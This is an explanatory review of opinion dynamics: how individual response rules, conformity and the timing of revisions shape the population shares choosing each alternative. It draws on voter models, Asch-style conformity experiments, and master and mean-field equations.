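# How mutual influence shapes the shares of a population that prefer each alternative

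## Choices, influence and the shares they produce

Opinion dynamics is the study of how views and choices in a population change as its members respond to one another. Social psychologists, economists, mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists all work on it. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, describes the field's central task as working out how population-wide patterns, such as agreement or fragmentation, emerge as individuals change their minds. When people choose among a few distinct alternatives, the basic pattern is each alternative's share, the fraction of the population that currently chooses it.

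In a population of 100 agents, each agent chooses between two alternatives, A and B. The agents might be voters choosing between two candidates, shoppers choosing between two brands, or committee members voting yes or no. At the start 60 agents choose A and 40 choose B, so the share of A, written x, is 0.6. Then the agents look at what others have chosen, and some of them reconsider. If one agent switches from B to A, x rises to 0.61. It may keep rising until everyone has chosen A, fall as agents switch to B, or settle with some agents choosing each. The outcome depends on whom each agent sees and how and when it reacts, as well as on the merits of A and B.

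### Choices, rankings and private preferences

A choice is the one alternative that an agent currently picks, while a ranking puts all the alternatives in order, possibly with ties. For two alternatives, a ranking adds almost nothing to the choice, but the number of possible rankings grows fast with the number of alternatives. Boudourides (2026), in *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks*, counts 13 for three alternatives and 75 for four. The extra detail matters when the available alternatives change. If a candidate withdraws from a three-way race, we can work out where her supporters will go from their rankings, but not from their first choices alone.

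An agent's private preference is the value it would give an alternative if it saw nobody else's choice. Its actual choice can differ from that preference. In *Iterating influence between players in a social network*, Grabisch and Rusinowska (2010) model yes-or-no decisions in which every agent starts with an inclination. An "influence function" turns the whole group's inclinations into decisions, which may differ from those inclinations. Starnini and colleagues mention several reasons why people express views that differ from their private ones. Taboos and pressure to conform mute what people express, and in negotiation people may exaggerate their views. They add that concealed views can produce surprises in secret ballots.

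The running example shows how large such a surprise could be. Suppose that 15 of the 60 agents choosing A privately prefer B, and that 5 of the 40 choosing B privately prefer A. Then 50 agents privately prefer A, 45 who choose it and 5 who choose B, so the private split is 50 to 50 while the visible split is 60 to 40.

Modellers differ on whether the private preference survives the influence. When Grabisch and Rusinowska let influence run for several rounds, each round starts from the decisions of the previous one, and the original inclinations have no further direct effect. Other modellers give each agent a lasting private preference that it weighs again at every revision. The two assumptions can produce similar choices while the pressure to conform lasts. Once the pressure lifts, an agent may return to its private preference, but only if influence has not changed that preference.

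"Opinion", the usual word in this literature, is broader than any of these terms. It can mean a choice, a ranking, a position on a scale from 0 to 10 or a degree of belief. The form an opinion takes limits how influence can change it. Two agents at 3 and 7 on a scale can agree by both moving to 5, but if one agent chooses A and another chooses B, there is no midpoint, so one of them has to switch for them to agree.

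### What a model has to specify

Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, put a wide range of models into a common form. The modeller specifies the possible states, each agent's starting state, who sees whom, the rule agents use to revise their states, and whether they revise one at a time or all at once.

The running example has only two states, A and B, but 100 agents can arrange themselves in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. The network of who sees whom can greatly reduce the number of cases we need to distinguish. In a complete network, every agent can influence every other equally, so it matters only how many agents choose A. The 101 possible counts, from 0 to 100, then describe the population fully, and the share x is enough to work out what is likely to happen next.

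In other networks, x alone does not determine the probability of each outcome. Grabisch and Rusinowska analyse a society of four in which a man follows a king, the man's wife and child follow the man, and the king's decision depends partly on chance and partly on how many of the four say yes. If two of the four say yes at the start, x is one half, but the probability that all four end up saying yes depends on which two they are. It is 9/19, or about 47%, for the king and the man, 2/19 for the man and his wife, and zero for the wife and the child.

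The rule agents use to revise their choices can be deterministic, such as "choose what the majority chooses", or it can involve chance, such as "copy one other agent picked at random", which mathematicians call the voter model. Small changes to a rule can reverse the result. If 60 of 100 agents start with A, and every agent sees all the others and chooses A whenever at least 51 agents chose it, all 100 choose A after one round. If the threshold is 61 instead, and agents choose B when it isn't met, all 100 choose B after one round.

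### Revising together or one at a time

Even in a population of two, the timing of revisions can determine whether people ever agree and which alternative they agree on. Grabisch and Rusinowska describe a married couple in which each spouse always follows the other. If the husband has chosen A and the wife B, and both revise at the same moment, he switches to B and she switches to A, and they keep swapping forever. If they revise one at a time, whoever goes first copies the other, and then neither has a reason to change again. They both end with B if the husband revises first and with A if the wife does.

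While the couple swaps, the share of A is one half in every round, so someone who watched only the share would think nothing was changing. The same can happen among the 100 agents. Suppose they form 40 couples who disagree and ten couples in which both partners choose A, so that 60 agents choose A. If everybody revises together, 80 agents change their choice in every round, but x stays at 0.6. If they revise one at a time in random order, each divided couple settles on A or B with equal chance, after which no one changes again. The final number choosing A is 20, plus two for every divided couple that settled on A. The average is 60, and in roughly seven runs out of ten the number is between 54 and 66.

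When agents revise one at a time to match their partners, the process must stop, because each revision removes one disagreement and the number of disagreements cannot fall below zero. When both partners revise at once, each switches to the choice the other is abandoning, so they still disagree.

The argument extends beyond couples. In the opinion game studied in *On the Impact of Social Media Recommendations on Opinion Consensus* (2022), one-at-a-time revision always reaches a stable state. The proof uses a quantity that plays the same role as the count of disagreements. Which stable state is reached can again depend on the order of revision. According to *Patterns of consumption in a discrete choice model with asymmetric interactions*, when influence between agents is symmetric, two-round cycles like the couple's occur only under simultaneous revision.

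When influence is not symmetric, a population whose members revise their choices one at a time may never settle. Suppose a wife wants to match her husband, he wants to differ from her, and both start with A. He switches to B, she follows, he switches back to A, she follows again, and the cycle never ends.

People seldom reconsider at the same moment, so letting them revise one at a time is more natural for most everyday choices. Simultaneous revision suits processes that run in rounds, such as repeated ballots in a committee. It also suits biology, where researchers first used voter models. *On Spatial Consensus Formation* explains that they counted time in generations, and changes took effect only when a generation was complete. The paper also reports simulations on a lattice where agents respond to their neighbours. Simultaneous revision produced three end states in these simulations that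 did not appear under one-at-a-time revision, and some of them included agents who changed their opinion at every step.

The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) treats both schemes as limits of a general one in which a randomly chosen fraction of the agents revises at each step. With one reviser per step in a population of 100, x can move by at most 0.01 at a time. In a large population the steps are so small that x follows a nearly smooth path, which differential equations describe well. To compare populations of different sizes, researchers usually let one unit of time contain as many single revisions as there are agents, so that each agent revises once per unit on average.

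### A process instead of a ballot

Voting theory also starts with a population's preferences, but it treats them as fixed and uses a voting rule to map them to one outcome. Under majority rule, the 60 supporters of A outvote the 40 supporters of B, so A wins, but the 40 still prefer B. The theory's best-known problem is that majority preferences among three alternatives can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), and this too can happen without any voter changing their ranking.

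Boudourides contrasts this one-shot mapping with a process in which social influence aggregates preferences. Agents revise their preferences, others see the changes and revise theirs in turn, and any collective result consists of the preferences the agents end up with. A vote held during this process would record only the shares at that time.

Unlike a fixed rule applied to fixed preferences, a process of this kind can lead from the same starting point to different results, as the married couple showed. It can also leave the agents with a ranking that none of them held at the beginning. In the model that Boudourides studies, an agent gives each alternative points according to its place in the rankings it sees, averages the points and ranks the alternatives by the result. For example, first place might earn two points, second place one and last place none. If the agent gives equal weight to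 someone who ranks A over B over C and someone who ranks C over B over A, every alternative averages one point. The agent then moves toward indifference among all three, a view that neither person held.

### Consensus, lasting division and endless change

Such a process can end in consensus, with every agent holding the same choice or ranking. It can also end in lasting division, where both alternatives keep supporters and nobody changes their mind any more, as with the couples whose partners agreed with each other but not with the couple next door. Or it may never end, with some agents continuing to change their minds indefinitely.

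Under a deterministic rule with simultaneous revision, the population eventually either stops changing or enters a cycle. The number of possible configurations is finite, so one must recur. Each configuration has exactly one successor, so the same sequence then repeats.

When chance affects choices, Grabisch and Rusinowska classify the possible long-run outcomes by finding sets of configurations that the population cannot leave once it has entered them. If such a set contains a single configuration, the population stops there. If there are several sets, chance and the starting point together determine which one the population enters. If a set contains many configurations, the population keeps moving among them, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes irregularly. The movement is irregular when agents occasionally pick an alternative at random. In that case x never stops changing, but the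 proportion of time it spends at each value settles down.

Timing can also determine which of these outcomes occurs. Boudourides constructs a case with two committed agents, one for A and one for B, who influence others but never change their own choice. Two ordinary agents start with opposite choices. Each is influenced mostly by the other and slightly by a different committed agent. If the ordinary agents revise at the same time, they swap choices forever. If they revise one at a time, the first to revise adopts the other's choice, and the group of four settles at three to one.

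Strict unanimity is rare in real societies, where Starnini and colleagues observe that consensus means sufficient similarity. One measure they give of how close a population is to consensus is the probability that two randomly chosen agents agree. For a 60 to 40 split, this is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, hardly more than the 0.5 of an even split. One divided by this probability is the effective number of alternatives, which is about 1.92 here and falls to 1 at consensus.

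### Where the models came from

Researchers in several disciplines arrived at these models separately. Friedkin and Johnsen (1997) trace one line from the social psychologist John French, who published a formal theory of influence within groups in 1956, to the statistician Morris DeGroot. In DeGroot's 1974 model, agents repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. In 1971 the physicist Wolfgang Weidlich adapted statistical models of interacting spins, the tiny magnets inside a material, to people who influence one another's decisions. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury introduced random copying in 1973 as a model of species competing for territory. The name "voter model" came later and appears in the title of Holley and Liggett's 1975 paper, *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*. *The Noisy Voter-Exclusion Process*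 (Jung, 2003) credits Holley and Liggett with introducing the model independently. The sociologist Mark Granovetter turned to individual differences in 1978. In his models each agent has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must choose an alternative before that agent does too, and groups with nearly the same average preferences can end up with very different shares.

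## How an agent responds to the choices it sees

Two agents can see the same 100 people and react differently. If 60 of the 100 choose A, an agent that copies one of them at random chooses A with probability 0.6, while an agent with a threshold of 61, meaning it chooses A only if at least 61 of them do, chooses B. Modellers compare these rules using the response function, p(x), which is the probability that a revising agent chooses A when the share of A it sees is x. We can plot p(x) as a curve against x, which runs from 0 to 1.

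### The shape of the curve

Proportional copying gives a straight diagonal line, p(x) = x. Independence gives a horizontal line, because the agent chooses A equally often whatever it sees, and the height of the line reflects its private preference. Anticonformity gives a downward slope, because the agent becomes less likely to choose A as A becomes more common. A threshold rule gives a step from 0 to 1.

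Researchers on cultural evolution call an agent conformist if its probability of joining the majority is higher than the majority's share of the group, so a mere tendency to join the majority is not enough. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* explains that if 70% of a group choose A, a conformist newcomer has a more than 70% chance of choosing A. With two alternatives, the agent's probability of choosing A is therefore lower than A's share when A is in the minority. This makes its curve S-shaped, below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

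An agent that sees only a few others can have a smooth S-curve even if it follows a rigid rule. In *Model 5*, part of a tutorial on simulating cultural change, each agent looks at three others picked at random. If all three agree, it follows them. If they split two to one, it joins the two with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D runs from 0 to 1. This is proportional copying when D = 0. At D = 1 the agent always follows the majority of its three, but that may not be the majority in the population. If 80% of the population choose A, the agent sees at least two A's about 90% of the time, so p(0.8) is about 0.90 rather than 1.

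It can also be unclear whether the share is of people or of choices. Suppose three people each choose A once and a fourth chooses B five times. An onlooker sees that most of the people chose A, but that B was chosen more often. The common definition of conformity as "copying the majority" doesn't specify which majority is meant. *Conformity in mate choice* points out this ambiguity in research on animals.

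### One formula for most of the curves

Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, put private preference and social influence into a single formula. The probability that an agent chooses alternative j is

P(j) = exp(λv_j) · s_j^f / Σ_k exp(λv_k) · s_k^f

Here v_j is the private value of j, λ is the weight the agent gives to private value, s_j is the share of j the agent sees, and f is the agent's sensitivity to other people's choices. The sum in the denominator runs over all the alternatives, so the probabilities add up to 1.

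With two alternatives, it is easier to work with the odds, the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Suppose an agent values A and B equally and sees 80% choosing A and 20% choosing B, a ratio of 4. The odds are this ratio raised to the power f. With f = 2, the odds are 16 to 1, so the agent chooses A with probability 16/17, or 0.94. With f = 1, they are 4 to 1, and the probability is 0.80. With f = 0, they are even, and with f = −1, they reverse to 1 to 4.

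A private advantage of 1 for B, meaning that λv_B exceeds λv_A by 1, divides the odds of A by e (about 2.72), whatever the value of f. For f = 1, the odds fall from 4 to about 1.47, and the probability of A falls from 0.80 to about 0.60.

| f | Response | Probability of A, equal private values | Probability of A, private advantage of 1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | conformity | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 1 | proportional copying | 0.80 | 0.60 |
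| 0.5 | weaker than proportional | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0 | independence | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| −1 | anticonformity | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Authors use different names for values of f between 0 and 1. Dvorak and Fischbacher call this nonconformity, while *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* calls an exponent of 0.5 anti-conformity. An agent with f = 0.5 still becomes more likely to choose A as A spreads, though less than proportionally, so in this report "anticonformity" means a negative f.

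As f becomes very large, an agent's response approaches a threshold. With f = 20 and equal private values, a share of 0.55 gives a probability of 0.98, so the curve is nearly a step at one half. To move the step elsewhere, the private preference must grow with f. For a threshold of 0.8, B's private advantage must cancel the ratio of the shares, 0.8/0.2 = 4, raised to the power f. At f = 20, this takes an advantage of almost 28. In this sense, Granovetter's agents, who have different thresholds, have very strong private preferences and respond equally strongly to others.

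### Unanimous majorities and their size

The formula is unrealistic when everyone an agent sees has chosen A. The share of B is then zero, so for any positive f the agent chooses A with certainty, however much it prefers B. In the best-known experiments on conformity, people who faced a unanimous majority still disagreed with it in most of their answers.

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, sat groups of seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one of the students in each group worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they agreed on a wrong line. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. On those 12 trials, the 123 real subjects chose the majority's wrong line 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, and some did almost every time, so the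 average describes few individuals well.

Asch also varied the number of opponents. Subjects gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 35.1% against four. Adding more opponents made little further difference, with error rates of 37.1% against seven and 31.2% against fifteen. Every subject saw all the others choose the wrong line, so a response function that depends only on the share would predict the same error rate for every group size.

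When one other person dissented from the majority by giving correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. In another version, the dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, and errors still fell to 9%. The correct line's share of the choices the subject saw was still zero in that version, but breaking the unanimity was enough for most subjects to choose it.

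Later researchers questioned the levelling off at three opponents. In 1968 Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley tested 154 students, who answered privately against two to seven opponents, and found that conformity rose in a straight line with the number of opponents. In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) finds flaws in both Asch's work and the 1968 experiment. Asch's publications disagree about how large his groups were. In the 1968 experiment, all the even-sized majorities faced men and all the odd-sized ones faced women, so the effects of group size and sex are mixed together.

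Bond therefore pooled 125 experiments that used Asch's line task. He measured conformity as how many more errors subjects made than a control group, in standard deviations. For subjects who answered publicly and face to face, the average effect was 0.86 with three opponents and 1.19 with eight. Each extra opponent added about 0.06, so Asch was roughly right that three opponents exert most of the pressure. But hardly any experiments used more than nine opponents, and 49 of the 125 used exactly three, partly because Asch had reported that three was enough.

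### Measuring private preference and influence together

Dvorak and Fischbacher avoid the problem at unanimity by treating s_j as the agent's belief about a wider group, of which the people it sees are a sample. The agent starts as though it had already seen a few choices of each alternative. If it starts with one imagined choice of each and then sees five people choose A, it estimates the share of A at 6/7, not 1, which leaves it some chance of choosing B. If it sees fifty people choose A, its estimate is 51/52. Larger majorities are therefore more persuasive, and they offer this as an explanation for the effect of group size.

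This explains why conformity rises with the size of the majority, but not why it levelled off in Asch's experiments, where subjects made no more errors against fifteen opponents than against three. With f = 1 and one imagined choice of each alternative, the odds of joining a unanimous majority are 4 to 1 with three opponents and 16 to 1 with fifteen, before allowing for private preference.

To estimate f, a researcher needs to know what each person would have chosen alone. If asked beforehand, people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Dvorak and Fischbacher instead inferred this private preference from other choices. They recruited 174 students at the University of Konstanz for an online experiment in which each student made 60 choices between two paintings and 60 between two answers to a factual question. For the first 50 choices in each task, the students saw nobody else's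 choice. For the last ten, they saw the choices of five others, who had chosen without seeing anyone else's.

The paintings and the answers came in sets of four, A, B, C and D. After each choice, the student marked on a slider how strongly she preferred the option she chose. Suppose she preferred C to A by 0.5 and B to C by 0.5. These add up to 1, and dividing by two keeps the result on the slider's scale, so the comparison through C predicts that she prefers B to A by 0.5. If the comparison through D gives 0.3, the final prediction is the average, 0.4. The method assumes that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers B to C and C to A also prefers B to A.

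In two of the three conditions, an outside evaluator looked at six choices, the student's own and the five she had seen, and picked one person to gain 10 euros in one condition or lose 10 euros in the other. Evaluators tended to reward people who shared their taste and punish those who did not. A student who expects punishment therefore has a reason to choose what the majority chose. Suppose four others chose A, one chose B, and the evaluator is equally likely to dislike either. The student's risk of losing money is 10% (half of one fifth) if she joins the four, and 25% (half of one half) if she joins the one. When the evaluator gives a reward instead, the same calculation gives her a better chance of winning it if she joins the minority.

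Without reward or punishment, the average estimate of f was 2.61 for the factual questions and 1.22 for the paintings. Private preference had more weight for the paintings, with a λ of 5.09 compared with 2.89 for the questions. A preference of 0.4 therefore multiplied the odds of choosing the favourite by about 7.7 for paintings and 3.2 for questions, in addition to any effect on what the student believed about others. For paintings, punishment made choices clearly conformist, while reward pushed the average f below 1 and a few students became anticonformist. Neither condition changed the response to factual questions, which stayed strongly conformist.

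The evidence for conformity is much firmer for questions than for paintings. The 90% range for f was 1.81 to 3.55 for questions and 0.57 to 2.13 for paintings, and the range for paintings includes proportional copying. The estimate for paintings also depends on the main model's assumption that students expect others to share their taste before they see any choices. Without that assumption, the estimate for paintings drops from above proportional copying to below it, at 0.58, while the estimate for questions only falls to 2.08. The main model predicted choices slightly better than the model without the assumption.

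An f above 1 also describes a student's response to the share she believes in, which is less extreme than the share on the screen. At the average estimates, a student with no private preference who sees four of five people choose an answer estimates its share in the wider group at about 0.63. She then chooses that answer with probability 0.80, which equals the share on the screen. For paintings, the probability is 0.70. Neither response is more than proportional to the share on the screen in this case.

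*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* is still a working paper, but the *Economic Journal* has published a companion study with a similar design, *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2025). The study tested choices about facts, taste and creativity. It also found that the prospect of punishment raised conformity, the prospect of reward lowered it, and anticonformity appeared only in specific circumstances.

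### Approval and information

People who go along with a majority may want its approval, or they may think it knows better. Psychologists call the first motive normative influence and the second informational influence. Asch found both when he interviewed his subjects. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others hid their disagreement because they took it as a sign of some defect in themselves. A few said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) add persuasion by good arguments and the wish to resemble other people.

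The two motives can produce the same curve. Take an agent with no opinion of its own that sees five people choose independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, a majority of three is right with probability 0.60, a majority of four with 0.77 and a majority of five with 0.88. If the agent chooses each alternative as often as it thinks that alternative correct, its response is close to proportional copying up to a majority of four. If each of the five is right 70% of the time, the figures become 0.70, 0.93 and 0.99, and the agent follows majorities of three and four more often than under proportional copying. An agent that cares only about approval could respond in the same way, so one could not infer its motive from its curve.

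Campbell and Fairey, whose work Bond reviews, expected informational and normative influence to grow differently with the number of opponents. The first person to disagree with us supplies the most information, and later ones mostly repeat it, so informational influence should rise steeply and then flatten. Disagreeing with one person causes little social discomfort, but disagreeing with three is awkward, so normative influence should start slowly and follow an S-curve. Bond's data cannot confirm either shape, because a straight line fitted about as well as any curve for two or more opponents, and only four of the experiments used a single opponent.

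Bond found that the effect of group size depended on the setting. When subjects sat in separate booths and answered privately, which should weaken the pressure for approval, each extra opponent added about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 when subjects answered publicly and face to face. That fits the idea that people seeking information keep learning from more opinions. But the result for booths comes from only ten experiments, and in the four experiments where subjects met the majority face to face but answered privately, larger majorities had less effect. Bond suggests that subjects may have become suspicious when a large group agreed on an obvious mistake.

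Paying for correct answers also helps separate the motives, because it raises the value of accuracy relative to approval. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Bern, each facing five confederates. Subjects made errors 33% of the time without payment and 25% with it, so some of the yielding was not an honest attempt to find the right line. The errors that remained with payment could reflect real doubt, or a desire for approval that outweighed the money.

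Paying people for accuracy can make them conform more when a task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 participants identified figures they had seen earlier while two confederates gave wrong answers. On the easy version, the chance to win 20 dollars for accuracy cut conforming errors by about half, to 15%. On the hard version, it increased them. We would expect this from people who want to be right, because other people's answers are more useful to someone who is unsure. However, the groups in that experiment were small, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results.

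People's motive for following the majority also affects whether they return to their private preferences once the pressure ends, since someone who took the majority's choice as evidence may have changed her mind.

### Following a majority is not yet conformity

Suppose 70 of 100 people choose A, 100 newcomers see their choices, and 70 of the newcomers choose A. Most newcomers have joined the majority, but there may be no conformists among them. We would expect 70 to choose A if each newcomer copied one person at random, or if the newcomers ignored everyone else and 70% of them privately preferred A.

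Social psychologists would often count the random copiers as conforming, because they join the majority more often than not. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* illustrates the stricter standard with a majority of 60%. Random copying gives a newcomer a 60% chance of joining it, and only a higher chance counts as conformity. With f = 2 the chance is 69%. Random copying leaves the shares unchanged on average, but even a slightly higher chance of joining the majority pushes the population towards consensus.

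An S-shaped curve in data on a whole population does not prove conformity either. Acerbi, Van Leeuwen and colleagues simulated populations without conformist bias and still obtained S-curves (*Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, 2016). In one simulation, agents copied a random member of a fixed group of five. If four of these five choose A while 60% of the population does, newcomers choose A with probability 0.8, and a researcher who compares this with 0.6 will conclude that they favour the majority. In another simulation, the S-curve appeared because agents liked one alternative less than the other.

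Averaging over different people can also hide strong responses. Suppose each agent chooses A once the share of A reaches that agent's threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the share of A is 0.3, 30% of agents choose A, and when it is 0.8, 80% do. The average response is p(x) = x, although no agent copies proportionally. Dvorak and Fischbacher similarly found it virtually impossible to infer the average f from the students' average behaviour, and had to use each student's predicted preference and repeated choices.

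Some researchers doubt that people are conformists in the strict sense. According to Eriksson and Coultas (2009), in *Are people really conformist-biased*, research in social psychology gives the idea little support, and one of the field's main theories, Latané's social impact theory, implies the opposite. In this theory, each additional person adds less influence than the one before. Bond uses a version in which influence is proportional to the number of people raised to the power 0.45. If eight people choose A, two choose B, and an agent picks each alternative in proportion to its supporters' influence, the result is the power formula with f = 0.45. The agent then chooses A with probability 0.65, compared with 0.8 under proportional copying.

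## From individual responses to the path of the shares

Over many revisions, the agents' sensitivity f to other people's choices can determine whether the population ends in consensus or stays divided. To see why, we turn one agent's response into an equation for the share of A.

### Counting the switches

Suppose n of N agents choose A, so the share choosing A is x = n/N. The network is complete, and at each step one random agent revises its choice. It chooses A with probability p(x), whatever it chose before. For simplicity, the share it sees includes its own choice, which makes little difference in a large population.

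The number choosing A rises by one if the revising agent was choosing B and now chooses A, and falls by one in the opposite case. The probabilities of a rise (U) and a fall (D) are

U = (1 − x) · p(x) and D = x · (1 − p(x))

With f = 2 and equal private values, the response function is p(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²). If 60 of 100 agents choose A, then p(0.6) = 0.36/0.52 ≈ 0.692. The number choosing A rises to 61 with probability 0.4 × 0.692 = 0.277 and falls to 59 with probability 0.6 × 0.308 = 0.185. Otherwise it stays at 60.

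After two revisions the number could be anything from 58 to 62, so we need to track the probability of every possible number. If P(n) is the current probability that n agents choose A, the probability after one more revision is

P(n) + U(n−1) · P(n−1) + D(n+1) · P(n+1) − [U(n) + D(n)] · P(n)

This is the master equation. The two middle terms are the probabilities of arriving at n from the number just below or just above, and the last term is the probability of leaving n. For 100 agents there are 101 such equations, which a computer can apply repeatedly to get the exact probabilities after any number of revisions.

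### The mean equation

On average, one revision changes the number choosing A by U − D, which simplifies to p(x) − x. In the example this is 0.092 of an agent. Each switch moves x by 1/N, and one unit of time contains N revisions, so the two factors of N cancel:

dx/dt = p(x) − x

In a large population, many agents revise before x has moved noticeably, so the randomness in their individual revisions averages out. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) states the exact result, which Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970. For any fixed length of time and any margin of error, the probability that the actual share stays within that margin of the equation's solution for that whole time approaches 1 as N grows. This version requires the slope of p(x) to stay finite, which rules out the jump in a threshold rule, but Roth and Sandholm extended the theorem to such jumps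 in 2013.

*Agent-based models vs ODE models*, a chapter of an online textbook, adds the condition that few agents revise at the same moment. For example, anticonformists with f = −1 have the response function p(x) = 1 − x, so the mean equation leads to an even split. But if they all revise together, a large population that starts with 60% choosing A alternates between 60% and 40%.

We can read the equation from a graph by drawing p(x) and the diagonal. A gains where the curve is above the diagonal, since p(x) is greater than x there, and loses where the curve is below it. A fixed point is a share at which the curve meets the diagonal. Agents may still switch there, but on average as many switch to A as away from it. If the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, the fixed point is stable, because a share slightly above it falls and a share slightly below it rises. If the curve crosses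 from below to above, any small departure from the fixed point grows.

For f = 2, the curve meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1, and only 0 and 1 are stable. The equation has an exact solution, in which (2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) grows in proportion to e^t. Starting from 0.6, the share of A reaches 0.73 after one unit of time, 0.86 after two and 0.94 after three. Starting from 0.51, it takes 2.3 units to reach 0.6, because the curve is close to the diagonal near the middle.

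The mean equation holds even when agents have different response functions. If each group g has its own response function p_g(x), the share of A within the group, x_g, changes at the rate p_g(x) − x_g. Averaging over the groups gives dx/dt = p̄(x) − x, where p̄ is the average response. A population whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 therefore has the same mean equation as a population of proportional copiers.

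This shortcut can fail if the agents' current choices affect how they respond. In *When Does Diversity Matter?*, Jędrzejewski and Mendes (2025) studied agents who sometimes conform and sometimes anticonform, and whose reluctance to switch differs between the two. They compared four populations with the same average tendency to anticonform but different distributions of it among agents. When each agent's tendency stayed fixed, two populations settled smoothly at different shares, one settled after shrinking swings, and one never stopped swinging. A single equation for x could not produce swings, because at any given x it moves the share in the same direction every time.

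### Why f = 1 is the dividing line

For any f, the power response with equal private values gives odds of choosing A of

p/(1 − p) = (x/(1 − x))^f

Suppose A has a majority, so that x/(1 − x) is greater than 1. If f is greater than 1, raising this ratio to the power f increases it, so p(x) is greater than x and the majority grows until everyone chooses A. If f is less than 1, the ratio falls, so p(x) is less than x and the majority shrinks toward an even split. By symmetry, the same holds for a majority choosing B. An even split is therefore stable when f is below 1 and unstable when f is above 1. When f = 1, p(x) = x for every x, so every share is a fixed point.

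The slope of the curve at one half determines how fast the shares move away from an even split or return to it. Taking logarithms of the odds and differentiating shows that this slope is f. A small departure d from an even split therefore changes at the rate (f − 1)d and becomes d · e^((f−1)t) after time t. The departure doubles every 0.69 units of time when f = 2 and halves every 1.39 units when f = 0.5.

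Small differences in individual behaviour near f = 1 can therefore produce opposite results for the population. Dvorak and Fischbacher's estimates for paintings are too imprecise to show whether f is above or below 1, so they are compatible with both consensus and a lasting even split. Their estimates for factual questions imply consensus in a large group if everyone sees everyone else and private preferences are equal.

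The dividing line doesn't depend on the exact form of the rule. In a model that Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral (2025), in *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models*, analyse, an agent abandons its choice with a probability equal to the share of the other alternative raised to a power α. The mean equation is

dx/dt = (1 − x) · x^α − x · (1 − x)^α

For α = f, this is the product of p(x) − x and x^f + (1 − x)^f. The second factor is always positive, so the two rules move the share in the same direction but at different speeds. Llabrés and colleagues also point out that α = 2 and α = 3 give exactly the same mean equation, although the individuals behave differently. At x = 0.6, an agent choosing B switches with probability 0.36 when α = 2 and 0.22 when α = 3. Agents with α = 3 switch less often in both directions, but the net flow is the same.

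### When chance decides

The mean equation omits the randomness of individual revisions. Over N revisions, the random part of the change in the number choosing A is typically of order √N, so dividing by N gives a random change in the share of order 1/√N.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the next approximation by expanding the master equation in powers of 1/N and keeping the first two terms. The result, called the diffusion approximation or Fokker–Planck equation, describes how the probability density P of the share changes:

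∂P/∂t = −∂/∂x [(p(x) − x) · P] + (1/2N) · ∂²/∂x² [(U + D) · P]

The first term carries the distribution along the path of the mean equation, and the second spreads it out.

If f is below 1, the share fluctuates around one half with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√(N(1 − f))). With f = 0.5, that is 7 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.7 points for 10,000. *Analysis of these models*, another chapter of the same textbook, reports a simulation of a game in which each alternative has a higher payoff when it is rare. The standard deviation of the share fell roughly as 1/√N, from 0.108 with 20 agents to 0.044 with 200 and 0.012 with 2,000.

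If f is above 1, chance can also determine who wins. Let w(n) be the win probability of A when n agents choose it. Traulsen and Hauert show that each step up in n adds D/U times as much to the win probability as the step before:

w(n+1) − w(n) = (D/U) · (w(n) − w(n−1))

For f = 2, the ratio D/U is (N − n)/n. Multiplying these ratios together gives binomial coefficients, so the win probability equals the chance of getting fewer than n heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

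| Number of agents | Win probability of A from 51% | Win probability of A from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | above 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

With f = 2, A's share must exceed one half by about 1/√N for A to win 98% of the time. This lead is 10 percentage points among 100 agents and 1 percentage point among 10,000. When f is closer to 1, the lead must be larger by a factor of about 1/√(f − 1), which is 2 for f = 1.25.

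At f = 1, the mean equation predicts no change, so any change in the shares comes from chance. If 60 of 100 agents choose A and each revises once on average, the number choosing A typically changes by about seven. The number has no tendency to return to 60, so these changes accumulate until the population reaches consensus. Biologists call this neutral drift.

A weak pull towards an even split may not keep a small group divided. Starnini and colleagues consider N agents who copy one another at random but also switch spontaneously at a rate ε. The equation for the mean share x that prefers one alternative, dx/dt = ε(1 − 2x), leads to an even split. But if εN is less than 1, the population spends most of its time near consensus, first on one alternative and then on the other. With ε = 0.01, this happens in any group of fewer than 100 agents.

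### Several alternatives and the replicator equation

The master equation soon becomes unwieldy as the number of alternatives grows. For 100 agents, there are 101 possible sets of counts with two alternatives, 5,151 with three and about 4.6 million with five. The mean equation needs only one line per alternative.

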